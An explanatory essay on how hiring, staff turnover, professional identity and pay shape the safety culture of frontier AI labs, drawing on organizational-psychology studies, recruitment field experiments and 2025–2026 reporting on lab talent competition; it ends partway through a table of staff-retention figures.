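# How hiring and professional identity shape the safety culture of AI labs

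## What safety culture and identity mean, and why staffing might matter

An organization's safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight it gives safety when safety competes with other goals, such as speed or revenue. The idea comes from nuclear power, and aviation and medicine adopted it later. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models. A company's staff may shape its safety culture through whom the company attracts and hires, who stays, and how those people see themselves and their employer.

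Suppose that testers at two AI labs each report, a week before a planned release, that the new model can walk an inexperienced person through most of a break-in at a bank. One lab delays the release for two months. The other releases on time and promises to watch for misuse. Perhaps the second lab was short of money, had a competitor about to release, or had no rule that required anyone to stop. Or perhaps the people involved in the decision were different, and more of those at the first lab thought that dealing with such warnings was their job.

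A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. These companies are called labs by habit, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, lists its industry code as 7372, for packaged software. Researchers at a lab devise and test training methods, and engineers build the software and keep the computing running. Labs also employ product managers, salespeople, security specialists, lawyers and recruiters. Safety staff are the employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the lab's models.

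Nobody on that list except the lawyers needs a licence. Reactor operators, airline pilots and surgeons have to satisfy an outside body before starting work, and can lose the right to practise. An engineer who trains a frontier model needs only a job offer, so the lab's own hiring determines who does the dangerous work far more than a hospital's does. That is much of the reason to study hiring.

### Safety culture and safety climate

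A group of nuclear experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in a report on that year's explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. For some years people used the term without agreeing on what it meant. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance calls for.

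This definition gives safety priority over other goals. The group wanted plant operators to declare that safety overrides production and project schedules when they conflict. The definition places safety culture in both organizations and individuals but does not specify which contributes more. The IAEA's later wording, reproduced in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, includes behaviors as well as attitudes, and institutions as well as organizations, but does not specify this either.

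The experts expected managers to answer "But this is what we do already", so they added an appendix of more than 140 numbered questions for examining a particular case. One question was what a maintenance worker would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. Another was how often production interferes with scheduled training. The experts reasoned that attitudes are invisible but have visible effects, which an assessor should look for. Later researchers do much the same through interviews, focus groups and workplace observation. Edgar Schein, a scholar of organizational culture, advised looking for places where people's conduct conflicts with official values, and then finding out what drives the conduct.

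Studying safety culture directly is slow, so most researchers send out a questionnaire to measure safety climate instead. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, define safety climate as the perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices that members of an organization share. Researchers therefore speak of a climate only when a team or a company broadly agrees. A typical questionnaire asks staff how highly managers rank safety, how openly people talk about it, how good the training is, and whether the procedures prevent accidents. In an AI lab, staff might rate a statement such as "My manager would back me if I asked to postpone a launch." Griffin and Curcuruto compare the result to a snapshot, from which one can infer something about the underlying culture.

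It is doubtful how much one can infer from surveys of safety culture. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* (Ellis, Falkland and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 51 definitions of safety culture and at least 220 questionnaires on culture or climate across industries. Results can also depend on the scoring method. In one French university hospital, the worst department's score for teamwork rose by more than 10% when researchers averaged the staff's answers instead of counting the share of positive ones. Low response rates can also skew results, because people who don't reply may differ from people who do. In a workplace where staff are afraid, those who don't reply may have the most important information.

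Climate questions have a more basic limit for anyone interested in staffing. They are about the workplace, so a high score could reflect careful people, good rules, or both. Some questionnaires also cover personal attitudes, such as fatalism about accidents. Griffin and Curcuruto report on a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies, here 22 of them) in which questionnaires that covered only perceptions of the workplace tended to predict accidents better than the mixed ones. This is weak evidence that surroundings matter more than character. The mixed questionnaires were muddled in other ways too, and the outcomes were ordinary accidents at work, which are very different from a reactor explosion or a dangerous AI model.

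### Identity, at work and in an occupation

Culture and climate describe how an organization treats safety. Identity concerns who people think they are, and the research on it uses three terms that are easy to confuse.

Organizational identity is what members see as central, distinctive and lasting about their organization. Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined it this way in 1985, and Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, describe it as a group's answer to the question "who are we as an organization?" If a family bakery that had always made its bread by hand switched to frozen dough, it might sell just as much, but the staff would still feel it was no longer the same bakery. Researchers disagree about whether such an identity lasts. *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, a 2000 reply to Albert and Whetten, argues that identity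 is fairly fluid because an organization's image and identity keep changing each other, and that this fluidity helps organizations change.

Identification is how far a person's sense of self depends on belonging to an organization. Ashforth and Mael, in *Social identity theory and the organization* (1989), called it a "perception of oneness" with a group. A schoolteacher who says "we" when talking about the school, and who takes a bad newspaper story about it as a personal insult, identifies with it. Whether someone takes such criticism personally is a fair test of identification. Ashforth and colleagues, in the 2008 review, cite research on the Port Authority, a public agency whose members felt anger, frustration and disappointment when the press attacked its reputation for compassion. A newly hired engineer may be able to recite what a lab stands for without feeling much about it.

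Professional identity is how people see themselves as members of an occupation, with its standards and duties. Because it attaches to the occupation, they can keep it when they change employers. The Holloran Center's *What Is a Law Student's Professional Identity* (2022) describes students absorbing the law's values and norms in stages, until they think, act and feel like lawyers. People can also act like professionals before they feel like them, as in *Provisional Selves*, Ibarra's 1999 study of junior consultants and investment bankers who had to look credible to clients long before they felt like advisers.

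These attachments could conflict on the day of the warning. An engineer who identifies mainly with the profession may ask what other engineers would expect, while one who identifies mainly with the company may ask what the company needs. The answer to that second question depends on how people there see the company's purpose and character.

Identification does not guarantee behavior. Ashforth and colleagues treat behavior as a probable result of identification and leave it out of the definition, because circumstances can keep people from acting on their identification. They give the example of an accountant with sound principles whose manager pressures her into falsifying the accounts.

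### The claim and its rival

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an ideal future in which all AI labs are "staffed and led by cautious researchers and executives". These people would have a security mindset, a term from computer security for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. The executives "would not be optimistic by nature". According to the paper, many of the people hired by labs with weak safety are indifferent to it, and these labs may have picked up their habits from universities, where researchers are under pressure to publish, or from startups, which prize speed. The paper gives no figures for these claims, and its ideal future is an aspiration rather than a finding.

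Testing the claim requires a more exact version. A reasonable one is that the lab that shipped would be more likely to wait if it had the staff of the lab that waited and was otherwise unchanged.

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story that shows how hard even this version is to define. A company hires a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but no other executive is concerned, and one says that competitors do far less. Outnumbered, the officer signs off on the release. After a hacker uses the model to attack a bank and nearly gets in, the officer asks for a delay, is refused, and resigns, bound to silence by a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor approves the next model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

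The problem in this story could be staffing, since one careful person among careless executives was too few. It could equally be structure, since the risk officer had no veto and had signed away the right to speak. The paper's practical advice is mostly structural: outside testers, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and a chief risk officer with a real part in decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues clearly do not think that good people are enough. They point out that NASA had the best scientists and engineers in the world when it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

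The rival view is that incentives and structure determine how a lab behaves, and that people are more or less interchangeable. If the two labs swapped staff, the one that shipped would still ship. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes the principle behind this view from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering, who holds that an operator's error is a product of the surroundings, so reducing errors requires changing the surroundings. Dobbe's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators agreed that the driver's conduct was the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine does most of the driving,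 which might well have affected a different driver too.

Incentives can distort honest people's behavior in the same way. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at a June 2024 workshop that rewarding workers for being accident-free can teach them to stop reporting accidents (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

Dobbe does not call people interchangeable, and ranks an open culture as the most crucial of Leveson's lessons. The extreme view that people are interchangeable is still useful because it can be tested. It would be wrong if labs with similar rules and commercial pressure treated the same warning differently, and those differences matched differences in their staff.

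### Why the two are hard to tell apart

The IAEA's experts thought safety culture depended on both the working environment and staffing. They wrote that the working environment greatly influences people's attitudes, and that managers get a good safety culture by shaping that environment. They also asked organizations to weigh attitudes to safety when selecting and promoting staff. Their appendix asks whether anyone can name a case in which attitude to safety decided whether someone became a manager, which would be a good question to put to an AI lab.

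Doing both is sensible for a plant that wants to be safe, but it makes it hard to tell which of them works. Suppose a survey found that staff at the lab that waited were far more cautious than staff at the lab that shipped. Three different explanations would fit that result. The staff's caution may have caused the delay. The lab's rules may have caused the delay and also, over the years, made the staff cautious. Or careful people may have chosen a lab that already had a reputation for caution, in which case the lab would have waited without them.

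Research on identification distinguishes two ways a person and an organization come to match. Ashforth and colleagues, following the management scholar Michael Pratt, call it affinity when people recognize an organization as similar to themselves (selection), and emulation when they change to become more like it (influence). The two are thoroughly mixed in a workforce that has been in place for five years, and the attraction-selection-attrition cycle, through which similar people apply, get hired and stay, keeps mixing them.

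Better data could help separate the attitudes people bring to a lab from those they develop there. Suppose recruits to the careful lab average 7 out of 10 for caution on their first day, and recruits to the other lab average 4. Two years later, the same groups average 8 and 3. If nobody has left, 3 points of the 5-point gap were present at the start and 2 developed afterwards. But if the least cautious people had quit the careful lab, its average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Even the initial gap may not be due to hiring alone, because the careful lab's rules may have attracted those applicants. And a gap in attitudes, whatever its cause, does not show that attitudes affected the release.

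Staff and structure also shape each other directly. The agreeable risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story got the job because of how the company worked. Employees can also shape the structure where they have formal power. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in governing the company. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the kind of people Anthropic hires could one day decide a dispute at the top of the company, though only because a voting rule lets them.

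Researchers could get better evidence by studying the same engineers before and after they join a lab or move to one with different rules. It would also help to study a lab that changed its rules while its staff stayed the same. Labs could do much of this research with their own interview notes and staff surveys, which outsiders do not have.

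## How joining and leaving make a workforce more alike

The best-known theory of how a workplace and its staff come to match is the attraction-selection-attrition cycle. Benjamin Schneider, an American organizational psychologist, presented it in a speech in 1985 and published it two years later as "The People Make the Place". Schneider argued that people of a certain kind produce a workplace's structures and procedures once enough of them have gathered there. Most researchers at the time explained conduct at work by structure, technology or leadership, which Schneider thought reversed cause and effect.

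The argument began as a criticism of research methods. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, pointed out that much of the evidence for the power of situations came from laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter assigns people to situations. Outside the laboratory, people pick jobs that suit them and quit jobs that don't, so they end up working among people rather like themselves. Experiments that assign people at random remove this sorting, so they can't show how much it matters.

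### The three steps

Billsberry (2003), in *The Role of Person-Organisation Fit in Attraction and Selection Decisions*, quotes the seven propositions of the 1987 article and explains the reasoning that connects them. The process has three steps, called attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations whose goals appeal to them. The organization hires those with the skills it needs, and ends up choosing people of similar character. People who turn out not to fit then leave, and those who remain, a less varied group than before, do the next round of hiring.

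Suppose a new AI lab has a reputation for releasing models quickly. Engineers who like working that way apply, and others apply elsewhere. The interviewers share this preference and favor candidates who talk about shipping something over a weekend. A few cautious people are hired anyway, but they find that they are always the ones slowing down launch meetings. They leave after a year, and the lab ends up incautious without anyone having intended it.

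Schneider had to explain how a workforce could become more alike when an organization needs people with many different skills. Schneider's answer was that people have many attributes, so colleagues can differ in their skills and still share most of the others. A lab's lawyers and chip specialists, for example, could hardly do each other's jobs, but they may well be equally optimistic about technology.

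Schneider's fifth proposition suggests that observers who try to separate the effects of staff and rules will overestimate the effect of the rules. When similar people behave similarly, an observer concludes that something about the workplace makes them do it. For example, observers could credit a lab's strict release rule for delays that its staff would have insisted on anyway.

Schneider expected an organization of very similar people to adapt so well to one set of conditions that it would fail when those conditions changed. He borrowed the phrase "dry rot" to describe this. A lab staffed entirely by people who worry about the same danger would also be vulnerable, because they may all miss a different one.

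### Why founders matter so much in the theory

The first employees have no existing colleagues to attract them, so Schneider starts the cycle with the founder. The founder's character shapes the organization's goals, those goals attract the first applicants, and the founder chooses whom to hire. Structures and procedures then develop from how these people handle the daily demands of staying in business. By the time the founder retires, the people who do the hiring were either attracted by the founder's goals or hired by those who were.

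Schneider's argument depends on the word "goals", which Billsberry complains he never defines. Schneider did write that founders don't consciously choose these goals, which emerge from the kind of people the founders are. So the goals are probably closer to a founder's habits than to a mission statement. In Edgar Schein's theory of culture, founders pass on their assumptions first through what they focus on and the criteria they use in decisions, and only later through formal structures.

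Giberson (2020), in *Embedding Leader Traits*, tested this on 32 organizations in the American Midwest, with a median of 27 employees. The head of each organization (18 were also founders) and 467 employees whose hiring the leaders had influenced filled in questionnaires on personality and values. Giberson compared each leader's whole profile with the average profile of their employees. The correlation was positive in 29 of the 32 organizations and averaged 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.

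A match between whole profiles is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people anywhere rate themselves higher on kindness than on love of power. A leader's profile would probably resemble that of a stranger's staff too. Comparing one trait at a time avoids this problem, but those results are weaker. Leaders who scored higher on agreeableness had more agreeable staff, but the other four personality traits showed no reliable link. Four of the ten values showed a reliable link, two of them only by a lenient standard. The leaders also asked the employees to take part, and may have asked the ones they got on with.

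Giberson also looked for links between leaders' characters and how their organizations ran, such as whether they used teams or paid bonuses. Only 9 of 165 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. On this evidence, a leader's character is weakly related to the character of the people in the organization and hardly related to its structures. But the structures studied included birthday celebrations and layers of management, which are quite different from a rule about who can stop a launch.

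### Do workforces really grow more alike?

The largest test measured only the end result, which is how alike an organization's managers were. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, used the records of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations who had filled in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality questionnaire, during a leadership course. Managers from the same organization resembled each other more than chance would predict. Industry also made a difference, but the organization had its own effect within each industry.

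This is decent evidence that firms differ in the kinds of managers they have, but the differences may be too small for anyone at work to notice, since a sample of that size can detect even those. The data also come from a single point in time, so they can't separate selection from influence. Only studies of the separate steps, such as joining and leaving, can help with that.

Direct tests have found little support for attraction. One of the first, *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), measured 14 psychological needs in 211 students, then showed them videotaped interviews with two invented employers. One employer rewarded individual performance, and the other rewarded loyalty and the success of the whole company. The students received a pretend offer from each and had to accept one. Those who chose the individualistic employer had a slightly stronger need for achievement,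 a difference that chance alone would produce about 8 times in 100. The other 13 needs made no detectable difference. All 14 needs together predicted the choice correctly 60% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more popular employer. Most of the students had never held a full-time job, and they may not have known which employer would suit them.

Billsberry's *ASA theory* (2004) tested attraction on real applicants and measured values instead of personality. It compared the values of 621 applicants for graduate jobs at nine British utility companies with those of each company and its staff, and did the same for a control group of students who were looking for work at the same time through university careers offices. Applicants to some companies and departments at first seemed to fit better than the control group, but the advantage disappeared when Billsberry compared would-be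 accountants only with other would-be accountants, and engineers with engineers. The graduates were choosing a type of work rather than a company. Careers staff also told Billsberry that students decide what job they want, then apply to every employer that offers it with a decent salary in the right place.

This result is a problem for some of the theory's standard examples. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, explains that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into those occupations. That is true and matches what Billsberry found, but it doesn't show that one accounting firm differs from another. Schneider's other main example does concern firms in the same business. It holds that Chrysler and Mercedes could not make their merger work because they had different kinds of people, but it comes without data. On the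 other hand, British water and electricity companies in the early 2000s may be about the worst place to look for attraction to specific firms, since few graduates are likely to have had strong feelings about which one they joined. AI labs are much better known and differ more in what they say about themselves.

A study of three South Korean companies gives attraction a larger role. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018), by In-Sue Oh and colleagues, followed the personalities and careers of employees at a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical company. The results here come from *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, a summary by the Fox School of Business, where three of the researchers worked. Selection did the most to make each company uniform, chiefly by narrowing the range of extraversion. Attraction contributed most to the differences between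 companies, chiefly in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset.

These two findings are consistent. If calm people apply to one company and anxious people to another, the companies will differ whatever their interviewers do. Interviewers at each company then turn down candidates who seem unusual, so the people hired are more alike than the people who applied. If AI labs work the same way, much of the difference between them already exists among their applicants. But the three companies were in different industries, so Billsberry's objection applies here too. People who applied to the bank may have wanted to work in banking, and might have been just as happy at another bank.

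Results on attrition conflict. Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, had unusually good data. They studied 529 people hired by a multinational oil company between 1964 and 1966, who all completed a personality questionnaire soon after joining. The theory predicts that the 174 who were still there fifteen years later would be more alike than the original 529, but neither their average scores nor the spread of their scores showed this. The sample was large enough to detect a very small effect. Bretz and Dreher concluded that personality was probably the wrong thing to measure, and suggested measuring attitudes, values and interests instead.

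Jackson and colleagues found the opposite in a 1991 study of 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks, one of several tests that Billsberry reviews. The more an executive differed from the rest of the team, the more likely they were to leave. The researchers measured difference by age, education and work history, which are at best a rough guide to what someone thinks. Still, someone who doesn't fit in is easier to notice in a team of ten than in an oil company.

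The most thorough recent test, *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025), used a large German survey that followed the same people from 2005 to 2017. The researchers divided workers into joiners, stayers and leavers to examine each process separately. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and people who were unlike others in their occupation were more likely to leave it. People who stayed in similar occupations also became more alike over the years, which neither hiring nor leaving can explain. All three patterns appeared in every period the researchers examined.

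This may also explain the oil company's results. An engineer who dislikes engineering leaves the occupation and appears in the German data as a misfit. The oil company's leavers also include engineers who moved to a rival for better pay, and they may have had the same personalities as the engineers who stayed. So the research gives fairly good grounds for thinking that people who train AI models resemble each other, but much weaker grounds for thinking that those at one lab differ from those at another.

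Except for Billsberry's values questionnaire and the bank study, all these tests of the cycle measured personality, and none measured attitudes to risk from the employer's own product. The closest measure was a "harm avoidance" scale in the student experiment, on which the two groups scored 50.8 and 49.9, no real difference. There was no reason to expect one, because the invented employers differed only in how they treated and rewarded staff. Schneider and two colleagues said in 1995 that the theory covers attitudes and values as well as personality, so worry about AI is within its scope. It is also easier to see why such worry would affect where someone works than why personality would. An extravert can be happy at almost any lab, but a person who thinks a lab's models could kill people has a definite reason to avoid it, or to join its safety team.

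### How fast the mix can change

The studies don't report how quickly a workforce becomes more alike, which matters for companies that can double in size in a year. Simple arithmetic shows what that speed depends on. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real lab.

Let *c* be the share of staff who are worried about AI risk. Each year a fraction *a* of the worried staff leave, and a fraction *b* of the rest. The lab makes *h* hires for each existing employee, and a share *q* of those hires are worried. Next year's worried share is then

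[*c*(1 − *a*) + *hq*] / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) + *h*]

The top line counts the worried people who stayed plus the worried people who joined. The bottom line counts everyone.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 staff, 400 of them worried (*c* = 0.40). Over a year, 30% of the worried staff and 15% of the others leave, so 280 worried people and 510 others remain. The lab is growing very fast and hires 2,000 people that year (*h* = 2), of whom 15% are worried (*q* = 0.15), which adds 300 worried people. The lab now has 580 worried people out of 2,790, so the worried share has fallen from 40% to 20.8%.

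Hiring alone would have lowered the share of worried employees to 22.5%, even if they had left at the same 15% rate as everyone else. Departures account for more of the drop if the lab makes only one hire for every ten employees (*h* = 0.1), which at these leaving rates means that it is shrinking.

| Worried share after one year, starting from 40% | 2 hires per employee | 0.1 hires per employee |
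|---|---|---|
| Worried staff leave at 30%, others at 15% | 20.8% | 33.1% |
| Everyone leaves at 15% | 22.5% | 37.4% |

The extra departures account for less than 2 points of the 19-point fall in the fast-growing lab, and about 4 points of the 7-point fall in the shrinking lab. If every worried employee of the fast-growing lab quit within the year, but 40% of the new hires were worried, the share of worried employees would end up at 31.9%, well above the 20.8% in the first example. In a lab growing this fast, hiring affects that share more than resignations do, although resignations get more news coverage.

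By the same arithmetic, to keep worried staff at 40% of the workforce when they leave at twice the normal rate, the fast-growing lab would need 42% of its hires to be worried, and the shrinking lab would need 76%.

When leaving rates are equal, next year's share of worried staff is a weighted average of the present share and *q*, so it moves toward *q* over time. In the fast-growing lab, it falls from 40% to 22.5% after one year, 17.2% after two and 15.7% after three, by which time the original staff have almost no influence on the figure. The shrinking lab would take eleven years to reach 22.5%. If worried staff keep leaving at a higher rate than others, the share eventually settles below *q*, at about 14% in the fast-growing lab and 6% in the shrinking one.

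The formula treats *q* as fixed, which is its least realistic assumption if Schneider is right. In the cycle, the people already at the lab influence who applies and who is hired, so a fall in the worried share this year would tend to reduce *q* next year.

The calculation also assumes that nobody changes their mind, but Rossetti and colleagues found that people who stay in similar occupations grow more alike. A modest amount of persuasion would outweigh the difference in leaving rates. If one in ten of the unworried staff at the fast-growing lab became worried by the end of the year, the worried share would be 28.7% instead of 20.8%. Persuasion could just as easily work in the other direction, especially where most staff are new and the worried are a minority.

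This count also leaves out seniority. It treats the 120 worried people who left the same as any 120 recruits, even if they included the head of testing and the only three people who understood how the tests worked. The share of staff who are worried also doesn't show how much influence they have over decisions. A lab where 20% are worried may delay a release if the chief executive is one of them, while a lab where 60% are worried may go ahead if none of them has a say in the decision.

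## What draws people to an AI lab

The share of recruits who worry about AI risk depends first on who applies, and the job advertisement, the pay and the company's reputation all affect that. For example, an advertisement for an engineering job that emphasizes salary and equity may attract different people from one that emphasizes the same job's work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Two field experiments, in Zambia and Uganda, tested the effect of job advertisements by changing the advertisement and keeping the job the same. Ordinary company records are poor evidence of this effect because employers that advertise differently usually differ in other ways too.

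### Career posters in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a job for health workers who would visit households in remote areas, and set out to hire two for each of 167 communities. It wanted skilled people, but officials feared that the prospect of a civil-service career would attract applicants who cared little about the villages. To test this, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two groups (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). The recruitment posters didn't mention pay in either group. In one, they presented the job as a way to serve the community alongside local health staff. In the other, they urged readers to "boost your career", listed higher posts such as nurse, and promised contact with medical experts.

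Once hired, everyone learned about the same career prospects and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should come from the kind of people the posters attracted. The researchers checked this by asking each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on career prospects, and the others put 12%. Twenty-two months later, the figures were 16% and 15%.

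The researchers questioned the 1,585 applicants who came to interviews. Applicants from the career districts had better exam results than the others (24.8 points against 23.3), and more of them hoped to reach a higher medical post (25% against 19%). They scored lower on prosociality, the wish to benefit other people (2.34 against 2.51). That score combined whether applicants expected to stay in the community with how closely they identified with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the career posters attracted less public-spirited people.

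The gap in prosociality disappeared among the people hired. Local panels chose recruits who scored 2.55 on prosociality in both groups, and the career recruits still had better exam results. In a simulation of random hiring from the same applicants, the career recruits scored lower on prosociality, at 2.46 against 2.54.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what applicants give up. In their model, a person applies if

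*pU* − *c* > *V*

where *U* is what the job is worth to that person, *p* is the chance of getting it, *c* is the cost of applying, and *V* is the value of their best alternative. *U* includes pay, career prospects and the satisfaction of helping. The government pays able and less able health workers the same, so as ability rises, *V* rises faster than *U*. The ablest people therefore lose the most by taking the job, and apply only if they care a great deal about the work.

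A simplified example, which ignores *p* and *c*, shows how career prospects change who applies. The job paid $290 a month. Suppose that people value the satisfaction of helping at between $0 and $300 a month. Someone who could earn $350 elsewhere will apply only if helping is worth more than $60 to them, and someone who could earn $580 only if it is worth more than $290. If the job also offers career prospects worth $100 a month, the first person will apply even if they don't care about the villages at all. But the most able applicants are now people who could earn almost $690 elsewhere, and they will still apply only if they are among the most devoted. A panel that hires the most able applicants therefore gets devoted people with either poster, and more able ones with the career poster.

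The career recruits also did better work. Over 18 months they made 29% more household visits and held nearly twice as many community meetings, while working similar hours. Births at health centers rose by 30%. The share of underweight children was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21% in the other districts, though that estimate is less certain. Exam results and the other traits the researchers measured explained only 44% of the difference in visits, so the posters had attracted people who were better in ways a panel couldn't have seen on an application form.

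### Pay leaflets in Uganda

Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, found a less comfortable result when studying how BRAC, a large charity, recruited women as part-time health promoters in Ugandan villages where nobody knew the job. Promoters gave health advice and checked on pregnant women. They had no salary but earned money by selling goods such as soap and oil. Their earnings varied so much that recruitment leaflets could truthfully give very different figures. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some leaflets advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), and others at least 7,000 (about $2).

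The high-pay leaflet attracted about three applicants per vacancy instead of two. But women who had volunteered in health care before were 36% less likely to apply if they saw the high-pay leaflet rather than the low-pay one, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely. The pay also changed what people thought the job was. In a separate survey, 47% of women who saw the high-pay leaflet thought promoters did the job mainly for money, compared with 40% of those who saw the low-pay one.

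This time the difference persisted among the women BRAC hired. When invited to donate privately to a health charity, recruits from the high-pay villages gave 55% less. They also provided fewer checks before and after births, and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some probably quit because they earned less than the leaflet had led them to expect. But the gap in quitting shrank by 40% once Deserranno controlled for how prosocial the recruits were.

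BRAC's recruiters looked for candidates who valued helping others, but they couldn't hire women who hadn't applied. They also couldn't have found candidates who valued helping by choosing the most educated, as Zambia's panels did, because the women varied little in education.

### What carries over to AI labs

The reassuring result from Zambia probably doesn't apply to frontier AI labs. Ashraf and colleagues say that its most important condition is that able people can do better elsewhere. Excellent engineers often can't, because few other employers pay them as much as a frontier lab does. They therefore have good reason to apply whether or not they care about the lab's purpose. Hiring the most able applicants then doesn't select for concern about danger, so a lab that wants such concern has to look for it separately, as Anthropic tries to do with a culture interview.

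The condition may have held for the labs' earliest staff. Most AI researchers entered the field long before it was a sure way to make money, as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* points out. If so, a lab could keep the same interviewers and standards and still hire less committed people than before, because the job has become so attractive.

The Uganda result depends on applicants knowing little about the job. Deserranno argues that people don't treat pay as a signal when they already know the position and the employer. Most AI engineers have firm opinions about OpenAI and Anthropic, so high pay there probably attracts more applicants who want money without deterring those who worry about safety, who would then make up a smaller share of the pool. A new team with no reputation is more like the BRAC villages, and people may take a surprisingly high offer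 as a clue to the team's purpose.

Prosociality is also different from caution. A health worker who cares about the village makes more visits, but an engineer who cares about sick people may want to release a model sooner.

### The pay contest

Meta, the owner of Facebook, used high pay to recruit for the "superintelligence" lab it set up in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta disputed the figure internally. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesperson called false. Andrew Tulloch, a researcher at the startup Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta offer of $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta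 also disputed. The exact sums are uncertain, but Fortune (2025) says that several sources confirmed bonuses of $100 million.

OpenAI evidently appealed to its staff's financial interests as well as their sense of mission. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'* quotes Altman telling staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". In the same message, Nolan reports, he said that OpenAI's stock had "much more upside" than Meta's and hinted at a review of researchers' pay. His chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", according to Quartz.

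Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company assigns each recruit to a pay level and doesn't negotiate it (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*). He argued that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", that money can't buy it, and that Meta's offers would select the wrong people. Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann, quoted by Sohail, said colleagues thought the best they could do at Meta was make money, while at Anthropic it was to affect the future of humanity.

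Refusing to match offers works as a filter, since the people most easily tempted by cash leave. But Amodei and Mann were hardly neutral, and the people who stayed had a financial reason to do so. Burleigh gives Anthropic's value in August 2025 as $61.5 billion. After its shares went on sale in November 2026, it was worth $1.35 trillion, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). At about 22 times the earlier value, a $5 million stake could have grown to as much as $110 million, before dilution from new shares. Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, but Altman's remark about upside shows that lab leaders expected staff to think about it.

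The listing raised $81 billion. Fore estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an average stake of more than $40 million, and that 598 employees other than the founders held over $100 million each. The average is a poor guide to a typical employee's stake, but it shows engineers how much an early job at a lab can be worth.

According to a source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Amodei was already worried about recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. Critics replied that Anthropic pays the most, The Next Web reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that some candidates for lab jobs now pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. That makes sense if a job could raise their salary by $200,000.

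The listing may also change the kind of money-motivated people who apply. Another 22-fold rise would make Anthropic worth about $30 trillion, so new recruits can expect excellent pay but probably not gains like those of the early employees. The job should appeal less to people who want to gamble on a huge gain and more to people who want to get rich with little risk. It is unclear whether either group is more careful about dangerous models.

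### Who moves where

Figures on staff movements seem to favor Anthropic. The most cited come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), and the data company Zeki, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

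| Lab | Retention of people hired in the past two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

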